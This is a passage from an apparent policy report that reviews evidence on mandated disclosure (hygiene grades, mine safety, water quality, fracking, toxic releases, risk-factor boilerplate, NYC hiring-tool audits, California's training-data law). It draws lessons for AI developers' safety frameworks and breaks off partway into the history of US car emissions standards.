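In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but customers had seen little of the results.

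*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after Los Angeles County restaurants began posting hygiene grades in 1998. Before then, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California and to admissions for other digestive disorders.

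The illness figure mattered most because the scores were suspect. A striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably ignoring some violations to spare restaurants a B. Lenient scoring would not reduce food poisoning, so the fall in admissions suggested that kitchens really had become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie published this finding. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited it in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

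Ho and colleagues then challenged the finding by extending the hospital records from five years to 26 and adding laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state and peaked around 1994, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch. Illness then fell across the region. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues ran the original model on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had just introduced grades. The estimated effect was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

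In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) still argued that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. The supposed effect also appeared throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had only begun to visit the roughly 20,000 restaurants that needed a grade.

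The re-analysis is the more convincing side of this dispute. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine scores or revenue, so those two results stand. The Los Angeles grades changed where people spent their money and what inspectors wrote down, but nobody has shown that they made diners healthier.

### Mine safety in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a finance law, also made listed companies include their mines' injuries and safety citations in their financial reports. They must also file a notice when they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. This information was already public because mine operators had to report it to the federal mine safety agency, which posted it on its website.

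Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to make these filings with mines whose owners did not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* summarises their results. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which is some evidence that the mines changed how they worked, since a purely cosmetic change would have had almost no effect on productivity.

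Because the facts were already available, the study isolates the effect of bringing them to investors' attention. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in a financial filing, mutual funds' ownership of it fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Share prices also reacted more strongly, with a median difference of 1.4 percentage points. Fund managers routinely read financial filings, and many probably never looked at the website.

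The main weakness is that listed companies differ from private mine owners and may have had other reasons to improve. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company, killed 29 people a few months before Dodd-Frank became law. Large companies may have become more careful after the explosion, regardless of what they had to file.

### Water suppliers and the puzzle of who was reading

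The water reports had a larger measured effect, although water customers had almost no way to punish a bad supplier. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to every household. Before the rule, they had averaged about one violation every two years. Mailing reduced their violations by 30–44% compared with smaller suppliers, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

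In a national study of 46,900 suppliers, Baker and colleagues found a reduction of about 33%, which lasted at least four years, until their data ended in 2001. They attribute most of it to disclosure itself. Mailing the report or posting it online may have added to the reduction, but that result was less robust. The Massachusetts sample was too small to separate the effects of these forms of disclosure.

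The suppliers' response is hard to explain, because nearly all of them are local monopolies, and a household that switches to bottled water still buys the rest of its water from the same supplier. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a commentary on the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead favoured a political explanation, in which suppliers feared complaints from voters. They thought suppliers were unlikely to have learned anything from writing the reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

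Fifteen years after the Massachusetts study, the same two researchers and Baker found that the national effect did not vary with customers' income, race, education or party, which they took as evidence against political pressure. They now thought it more likely that compiling the report had led suppliers to improve their processes, though they had no data on those processes. The evidence for either explanation is thin. A uniform effect doesn't rule out political pressure, because a manager in any town might dread an angry public meeting. If compiling the report did lead suppliers to improve, a reporting duty can improve safety even when hardly anyone reads the report.

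Some of the improvement may also be illusory. Earlier research in Massachusetts had found that suppliers took extra samples to keep the share that tested positive for bacteria below the legal limit, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally. They did test whether suppliers had added more disinfectant to kill bacteria, which would have increased violations for its carcinogenic by-products, and found no sign of it. Throughout, suppliers faced legal limits on contaminants as well as the duty to report, and a "violation" had a clear meaning because regulators had already set those limits.

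### Fracking, where firms disclosed what they did

Fracking operators pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas, and the process brings large amounts of salty, often toxic wastewater to the surface. From about 2010, many US states made operators disclose where each new well was, who ran it and which chemicals the fluid contained, but not what happened to nearby streams. Of the disclosure rules that appear to have worked, this one comes closest to requiring firms to report their practices rather than outcomes.

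Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, measured the streams separately. They combined records of 154,324 wells with 325,351 water readings taken from 2006 to 2019, and tracked four salts typical of fracking wastewater. Because states introduced their rules at different times, the researchers could compare changes in fracking areas after each rule with changes in nearby areas without fracking. Salt concentrations fell by 9–14%, although the change in bromide, one of the four salts, was generally not statistically significant. Salt levels normally spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces most of its wastewater, and those spikes shrank by 22%. Spills and leaks also became less likely.

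Placebo tests supported the result. Bonetti and colleagues found no similar decline in other kinds of water pollution, or in places with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. Leuz, summarising an earlier draft, attributed only about 14% of the improvement to a slowdown in new wells.

Pressure from local people seems to explain much of the effect. After the rules took effect, local newspapers covered fracking more, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and protests became more frequent. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and where listed companies owned more of the wells. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because a county with an active environmental group may also have stricter officials or more cautious operators. Some states also tightened their wastewater rules during the same years, but the main result held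 when the researchers allowed for this.

Publishing a list of chemicals would probably have achieved much less if nobody could test the water. The disclosures made it easier for outsiders to find the wells and know which substances to look for. Outsiders still usually could not trace pollution in a stream to one operator, so the whole industry came under pressure, as well as particular firms.

### Heart surgery and crash tests

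In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that the adjustment formula leaves out. Surgeons could therefore improve their published rates by operating better or by declining patients who looked likely to die.

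A 2003 study by David Dranove and three colleagues compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere. It found that operations shifted towards healthier patients. Patients found somewhat more suitable hospitals, but care cost more overall and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients. Ho and colleagues cite the study as a case where disclosure reduced social welfare. Its main limitation is that it covers only the first few years, and better risk adjustment might since have reduced the incentive to avoid difficult patients. Although the published measure was a very important outcome, surgeons could still manipulate it because they controlled which patients entered the calculation.

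Carmakers have less control over a crash test, because the tester chooses the speed, the barrier and the dummies. The US government has published the results of such tests since 1979 and converted them to star ratings in the 1990s. Its frontal test ran at 35 miles an hour when the legal standard used 30, so the results distinguished between cars that were all legal to sell. When the European programme Euro NCAP published its first ratings in 1997, carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo's S40 did so within months. The ratings let buyers see the difference at a glance and gave rivals a specific target.

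Crash ratings are the clearest example here of a race to the top, but they are a poor natural experiment. All the major carmakers faced the tests, so there is no comparison group, and seat-belt laws, airbags and better roads also made driving safer over the same decades. Carmakers also designed for the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings in a test that strikes the front corner on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating on the passenger's side. Some makers had evidently strengthened the side that earned the rating. The institute could respond by rating the passenger's side too, which shows the value of an outside tester who can change the test.

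### The Toxics Release Inventory and reductions on paper

Since the late 1980s, US law has required industrial plants to report each year how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and by more than half in 22 states. Officials credited the public's "right to know", and other disclosure laws followed.

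The fall was large, but its cause is hard to establish. The law applied to plants across the country at the same time, and no comparable figures exist from before it, so studies of the inventory have to begin after disclosure had started, as Bonetti and colleagues note. Ordinary pollution rules were also tightening. Plants tended to release less when chemicals limited under the Clean Water Act made up more of their water releases, which suggests that the limits caused some of the reduction. Reductions were larger in states that had set reduction goals, even though most of those states had no penalty for missing them.

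A second dispute is whether the reductions happened at all. Plants can often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can report a lower figure by changing the formula it uses for the estimate. Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate reductions. Suppose a plant must report a solvent if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. It uses 10,100 pounds, of which 2,000 escape. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases about 1,960. It no longer has to report the solvent, so the public record shows a fall of 2,000 pounds when the real fall was about 40. In a paper for a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) workshop, Lori Snyder, later Lori Bennear, examined how such thresholds affect the reliability of the inventory in Massachusetts.

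When regulators check plants' reports, reported pollution can rise because the reports become more accurate. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that expects an inspector to check its figures may report more pollution even if it has not released any more. Some of the national decline in reported releases was probably real, since it was large and many plants took part, but the inventory's totals alone cannot show how much.

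### State laws that made plants write a plan

Of these cases, US state pollution-prevention laws are the most similar to a law that makes an AI developer write a safety framework, though the resemblance is not close. They required each manufacturing plant to review its production processes and draw up its own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. These were management-based rules, so the states did not prescribe a technology or a pollution level.

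Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that management-based rules can work when firms differ widely and officials find it hard to monitor results. Both conditions apply to AI safety. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe a similar approach to chemical accidents. Under the chemical industry's own Responsible Care programme, managers must assess potential accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell people nearby about the risks. The programme doesn't set a required level of safety, so managers can choose their own goals and may avoid difficult ones.

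Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this with records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, comparing plants in the fourteen states that had such laws with plants elsewhere. Bennear looked at changes in the total pounds of toxic chemicals that plants released, at their pollution prevention activities and at the number of chemicals they reported. Plants that had to plan reduced their releases by more than the others did and were more likely to adopt "source reduction", which means creating less waste, for example by replacing a solvent, instead of capturing it at the end of the process.

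This is the best evidence that requiring a firm to write a plan can change what it does, even when the law sets no target. The finding on source reduction matters because a plan should work by leading engineers to review the production line and change the process. A plant that only wanted to look better could have adjusted its estimates instead.

The result is less certain than one would expect from the number of plants. The pollution figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, so some reductions may again exist only on paper. States that pass planning laws may also care more about pollution. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between states, but not the effect of an inspection campaign that began in the same years as the law.

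A planning duty may also become less effective over time. In the first review of a factory, managers can find a leaking valve or a wasteful cleaning routine, but by the fifth they have already made the cheap improvements and may copy out the previous plan. An early fall in pollution therefore doesn't show that plants will keep improving, and a law that works by getting managers to take a fresh look at their plants may need something else to sustain its benefits.

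The planning laws also relied on conditions that AI developers mostly lack. Every large plant had to publish its releases in pounds, whether or not it was subject to a planning law. Bennear therefore measured the effect of adding planning to the disclosure of outcomes, not the effect of planning alone. A manager could set a goal of 20% fewer pounds and see a year later whether the plant had met it. Planning could also save enough money to cover its cost, since a plant that wastes less solvent buys less of it. Some states added outside expertise. In Massachusetts, a planner certified under state rules has to approve the plan. An AI developer can write an equally thorough plan, but it has no comparable annual figure for catastrophic risk, and reducing that risk saves it little money in an ordinary year.

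### When disclosure changed conduct

Disclosure had its clearest effects when the reports covered a measurable result and readers could penalize the firm for a bad one. The mine study is strong evidence that the reader matters, because only the audience changed while the facts stayed the same. The water study is an exception, since the most likely readers of those reports were the supplier's own staff. Disclosure also worked better when firms were easy to compare. A star rating or a count of violations lets anyone rank firms without knowing how they work, and firms that can see the ranking know whom they have to beat. But a simple ranking also shows firms what they can neglect without hurting their rank, as the heart surgeons and some carmakers discovered.

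| What firms or officials reported | Who measured it | Who could act on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene grades | County inspectors | Diners | Higher scores; revenue followed grades; the 20% fall in illness did not survive re-analysis |
| Mine injuries and citations | Companies and federal inspectors | Investors | Injuries down 13%, citations down 11% |
| Drinking-water violations | Suppliers, against legal limits | Voters and suppliers' own staff | Violations down about a third for at least four years |
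| Fracking wells and chemicals | Operators reported; others measured the water | Local groups, newspapers and investors | Salt concentrations down 9–14% |
| Deaths after heart surgery | State agencies, from hospital records | Patients and referring doctors | Healthier patients selected; worse outcomes, at least at first |
| Crash-test results | Government or independent testers | Car buyers | Makers competed on the test; no comparison group |
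| Toxic releases | Plants, often by estimate | Neighbours, investors and regulators | Reported releases down over 45%; the real fall is disputed |
| Pollution-prevention plans | Plants, through their reported releases | Plant managers and state officials | Larger falls in reported releases; more source reduction |

Almost every success in this table involved a measurable outcome, usually one that occurred often. Researchers could detect a 13% fall in mine injuries because miners get hurt every year. The fracking rules and the pollution plans come closest to disclosure of practices, but in both cases people could still measure the pollution. None of these studies tested what happens when firms describe their precautions against a rare disaster whose likelihood no one can measure. Their results don't automatically apply to a safety framework that describes practices but gives readers nothing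 to check the description against.

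## Text studies: when company reports turn into boilerplate

When a firm reports what it does about a risk and nobody can measure the result, researchers have little to study except the wording of the report. Accounting researchers have the most practice at this. Thousands of US listed companies file annual reports each year with a section on the risks they face, and critics have long complained that much of that section is boilerplate.

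### How to measure vagueness

Suppose two drug companies worry about running out of glass vials. One writes, "We depend on outside suppliers, and any disruption to their operations could have a material adverse effect on our business." The other writes, "We buy 70% of our vials from Halden's Texas plant, which a flood closed for 19 days in March 2025." Both sentences have 20 words, but most of the usual measures clearly distinguish them.

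| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Vague sentence | Specific sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Names, places, dates, times, percentages and sums of money, as a share of all words | 0 in 20 words | 5 in 20 words |
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that is extremely common across firms that year | Probably all 20 | Probably none |
| Stickiness | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the firm's own previous report | All 20 if reprinted | All 20 if reprinted |
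| Fog index | 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables) | 16 | 8 |

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, devised this specificity measure, which uses software to pick out names and amounts. Students who scored a sample of the text by hand largely agreed with the software. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, applied the other three measures and a similar count of specific terms to US annual reports. The median report had about 51 specific terms per 1,000 words. Its Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, was 21.

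A bad score can have an innocent explanation. Text may stay the same from year to year because the risk hasn't changed. Rivals may share a phrase because it has an agreed meaning, and a regulator who imposes a standard form to make reports comparable will also make them look more like boilerplate. On the other hand, if the second drug company reprints its sentence in 2030, the text will still be specific and readable, but five years out of date. Some researchers count a longer risk section as more thorough, while Dyer and colleagues treat growing length as a possible obstacle to readers.

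### When US risk warnings became compulsory

In 1995 Congress gave companies a reason to write about their risks voluntarily. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act protects a company from investors' lawsuits over a mistaken forecast if the forecast came with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, required most listed companies to include a risk section in their annual reports.

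In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared companies that were likely to face investor lawsuits with companies that were not. While risk sections were voluntary, the likely targets wrote more, revised the text more each year and used plainer language. After the sections became mandatory in 2005, the other companies improved on all three measures, narrowing the gap. The mandate therefore seems to have worked on companies that previously had little reason to write careful risk sections.

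Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether the text was informative by checking whether companies that wrote more about risk than expected had more volatile share prices a year later. In the voluntary period, the risk sections of lawsuit-prone companies were significantly more informative than those of other companies. After the mandate, there was no significant difference. Nelson and Pritchard interpret this as convergence, which fits the improvement in the text, but the difference could also have shrunk because the lawsuit-prone companies' risk sections became less informative.

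Annual reports as a whole deteriorated over roughly the same years. Dyer and colleagues studied 75,991 of them, from 1996 to 2013. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, the amount of boilerplate and of text carried over from the previous year tripled, and the text became less specific. The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth: asset valuation, internal financial controls and risk factors. Each expanded sharply when a new rule took effect.

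Companies to which a rule was less relevant often responded with especially repetitive and generic text. Disclosure rules risk this result because a duty to discuss a topic also applies to firms with nothing to say about it. The finding also helps reconcile the two studies. A company that once wrote nothing about risk may improve its reporting by adding a few readable pages, even if those pages make the average annual report longer and duller.

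Dyer and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not directly measure how useful the text was. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any one finding. A risk section can evidently contain a good deal of standard wording and still tell investors something. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that riskier companies disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the type of risk they actually faced.

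Readers seem to learn more from specific text. Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more, and trading volume was higher, around the time a company filed a more specific risk section. As a placebo test, they assigned the specificity scores of 2006 filings to the years 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section, and found no effect. They also studied analysts at Morgan Stanley, who have to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company. The gap between the two valuations reliably predicted how far the share price would end up from the analyst's main forecast, but only for companies with more specific risk sections.

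Companies that had more to lose by informing competitors wrote less specific reports. This is a legitimate reason to be vague, but a regulator who reads only the text can't easily tell whether a company is protecting itself from competitors or trying to hide something.

### The legal case for saying little

The 1995 law protects companies that warn investors, so lawyers have reason to write warnings broad enough to cover whatever might happen. Congress foresaw this and stated that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". A federal appeals court denied one company protection because its cautionary language "remained fixed even as the risks changed". The threat of losing protection may explain why the companies most likely to face lawsuits wrote better risk sections.

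The SEC's mandate extended the same protection to companies that had not sought it. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that a compulsory risk section may also count as meaningful cautionary language. Companies that began disclosing risks only after the mandate went on to publish more forecasts, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), apparently because their managers felt safer making predictions. The forecasts gave investors information that the SEC had not asked for.

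Broad warnings can also displace useful ones. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from food labels. After US law made manufacturers declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Shoppers with a sesame allergy then have fewer products to choose from.

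The incentive is stronger when a firm describes its own precautions. Suppose a food company writes, "We test every batch for salmonella before it leaves the factory." If one batch goes out untested and customers fall ill, their lawyers will quote that sentence. They can do much less with "We are committed to the highest standards of food safety." Companies therefore have a legal reason to publish the second sentence, whether they test every batch or none. AI developers face the same choice, because their safety frameworks consist largely of statements about their own precautions.

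### Reports on minerals and sustainability

Readers can also draw the wrong lesson from a candid report. The Dodd-Frank Act made listed companies report whether their products contain minerals that may have financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* argues that it is unrealistic to expect investors or consumers to discipline supply chains by reacting to these filings. These readers may take a company's admission of exposure to conflict minerals as a sign that its managers are honest and competent, and reward it without asking it to change suppliers.

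One result was more hopeful. A non-governmental organisation had scored some of the companies' filings on their checks and commitments, and companies with higher scores had higher revenues. This could mean that customers reward careful companies, but companies with higher revenues can also afford more compliance staff.

The European Union's much broader rule, Directive 2014/95/EU, has required large companies since 2017 to report on the environment, their employees, human rights and bribery. The University of Auckland's *When climate reporting fails to create impact* (2024) reports that Charl de Villiers and fellow researchers analysed companies from 2009 to 2020 and found no substantial improvement in social and environmental performance, either over time or compared with US companies. De Villiers suggests that the directive lacked detailed guidelines, auditing and serious penalties. Many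 large companies may also have been publishing such reports already, in which case the directive changed less than its wording implies.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 avoids some of these weaknesses because it requires figures from an independent auditor. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an annual bias audit, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 45 divided by 50, or 0.9. US officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no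 minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software, and one can escape the law by saying that its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit cannot conclude that the law required one. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

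The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. People in the audit industry interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. That decision may have been rational. The fine for not publishing is at most about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Publishing the audit would give the plaintiff evidence, and the employer has no assurance that an honest audit would protect it.

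*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later covered all 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers were not hiding every bad result. This is consistent with the earlier count, because an audit with dozens of ratios falls in this group if just one of them is low.

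The numbers often meant little. Some auditors had invented applicants and given them random scores. Several employers appeared to have posted the same results, which the law may permit because it lets an auditor pool data from different users of a tool. A candidate reading such an audit could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted it.

Even genuine results were uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example another 25 people applied without stating their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 45 of 125 women, or 36%, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 on this extreme assumption, compared with 28% if they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the rest.

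These audits are full of names, dates and percentages, so they would score high on a measure of specificity. A legal duty to publish a number prevents vague wording but doesn't ensure that the number describes what the firm does.

Enforcement was also weak. The responsible city agency relied on complaints, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025. Later that year, the New York State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and identified at least 17 possible violations, whereas the agency had found one problem among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The agency has since promised to be more proactive.

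### California's summaries of training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, makes developers of generative AI describe the data they used to train it. Supporters wanted to help people protect their personal information and copyright, and to reduce bias. Before the bill passed, industry groups objected that it would expose trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give general ranges instead of exact counts.

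Shen and colleagues examined the first responses to the law. OpenAI posted a short document that refers to "a variety of data sources, including publicly available data". Google published a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, which at least acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the published statements was specific enough to protect anyone's data or make developers change their practices.

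They attribute this to three fallacies in the design of such laws. One is a "specification gap", where the required information cannot serve the law's purpose. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book needs a way to search the training data, and learns almost nothing from a statement that the data include copyrighted works.

An "enforcement gap" exists when nobody checks what firms publish. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that describes its data fully may invite a copyright suit that costs far more. Nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model, have the same weakness. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped doing so.

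An "impact gap" remains if accurate information changes nothing. If every capable model learned from most of the public internet, a customer who objects has no alternative. Shen and colleagues recommend standard forms, an agency with clear responsibility, and more help for journalists, academics and other intermediaries who can interpret the disclosures for the public. The EU already gives developers a template for their data summaries. A standard form would have made the difference between Anthropic's summary and the others clearer, but it would not have shown whether any of them was true.

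### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that failures like these are typical and that lawmakers should stop using mandated disclosure altogether. They say that most disclosures cover complex and unfamiliar subjects, so a full one is too long for ordinary people to read or understand. A simple one is easier to read but also easier for firms to manipulate. They add that disclosure rules do large hidden harm, since a legislature that has passed one may neglect better policies.

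An essay in The Regulatory Review replies that the result of disclosure depends on how it is designed. People skip the fine print on a credit card application but look at calorie counts. Firms may also respond even when consumers don't. After the US Medicare programme published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at centres with poor ratings, although patients did not move elsewhere. Part of that fall may be chance, since centres with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next. The essay treats manipulation of published figures as a sign that firms care about them and a reason to improve the measure.

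One alternative to mandatory disclosure is voluntary disclosure. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to post their hygiene grades. Only 57.6% of inspections led to an online grade, and 48% of the restaurants that didn't disclose their grade had earned an A. Diners who assumed the worst about these restaurants, as they should under the theory of unraveling, would often have been wrong. Minimum standards are another alternative, but they can keep out cheaper products that some customers would prefer.

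Ben-Shahar and Schneider are most persuasive about long documents for consumers and less persuasive about reports read mainly by officials, researchers and competitors, who have the time and training to use them. But the essay's success stories, like those among the natural experiments, involve a rating or a measured quantity. When a rule requires firms to describe their practices, lawmakers can still set the format, define which firms it covers and penalize omissions, but they can't create a missing measurement through better design of the rule.

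### What researchers cannot learn from the text

The drug company with the vague sentence may have three vial suppliers and six months of stock. The other company's sentence is a much better disclosure, but it describes a worse practice, which is depending on a plant that floods. A researcher who took specificity as a sign of lower risk would rank the two companies in the wrong order.

Specific text can also reassure people for poor reasons. In the experiments in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, people were more willing to invest when they read more detail about a risk's causes, apparently because the risk then seemed knowable, and less willing when they read more detail about its consequences. A company could exploit this by explaining at length how an accident might start and saying little about how bad it would be.

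Text measures are more reliable for the narrower question of whether a reader could check a claim. Nobody can show that the vague drug company sentence is false, but a reporter could check the specific one by telephoning the plant in Texas. Studies of AI developers' safety reports can apply the same test, but a checkable statement helps only if somebody has the access and the motive to check it.

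## Car emissions standards and other attempts to force technology

On 31 December 1970, the United States adopted its most famous technology-forcing standard. Amendments to the Clean Air Act required a 90% cut in hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide from new cars by the 1975 model year, and a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. To implement these cuts, the EPA set limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and carmakers could use any device that worked.

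Ford's Lee Iacocca warned that the 1970 emissions limits could stop car production in the United States, but production continued. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) found that new US cars now emit over 99% less of the regulated pollutants per mile than cars did before federal limits began in the 1960s. However, the industry missed every original deadline, and the last of the 1970 limits took effect only with 1994 models.

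### What was possible in 1970

Chemical companies were already selling catalytic converters for mining machinery in the 1950s. In a converter, hot exhaust passes over a metal such as platinum, which makes leftover fuel and carbon monoxide burn to water and carbon dioxide. According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), a history written for the US transport department, the carmakers' joint research group decided in 1957 that converters were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons. The main obstacle was the lead that refiners added to petrol, which ruined the catalyst. The group thought it more practical to look for a catalyst that could survive lead than to take the lead out of petrol.

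California tried to speed things up with a law that would make exhaust controls compulsory within a year of the state certifying that practical devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from outside firms. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls for the 1966 model year. They adjusted carburettors and ignition timing instead of buying any of the four certified devices. According to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), many independent developers then left the field because they considered California's process too unreliable to justify the investment.

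In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of emission controls. The companies settled that October, so no court ruled on the charge, but the suit probably made Congress less willing to trust the industry's claims about what was feasible. In January 1969, Chrysler's head of emission control, Charles Heinen, had presented a paper, "We've done the job—What's next?" According to Johnson, Heinen doubted that exhaust was much of a health problem and estimated that developing further controls would cost $10 billion.

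### The extension requests and the court

Congress had allowed the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology was not available and the delay was essential to the public interest. Five manufacturers applied for a suspension in the spring of 1972 and testified that they had nothing ready for mass production.

One of the carmakers' suppliers, Engelhard, contradicted them. The precious-metals company, which was developing a converter with Ford, said its device had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and would probably last the full 50,000. Ford objected that Engelhard had used purer petrol and oil than drivers would be able to buy. Later that year, Engelhard announced that a converter had lasted 50,000 miles. It also told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier to punish it for speaking out. Chrysler said its reasons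 were economic.

William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the extension in May 1972, and four of the companies challenged his decision in a federal appeals court. Leventhal (1973) wrote in the court's opinion, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, that the EPA had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles.

The EPA had therefore predicted each company's results by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, it used a factor of 0.80 without explaining why, which implied that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 and pass under the EPA's factor, but would emit 0.75 and fail under the Academy's. General Motors (GM) had done little testing of the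 best type of catalyst, so the EPA combined exhaust data from a GM engine with performance data from converters tested mainly on Fords.

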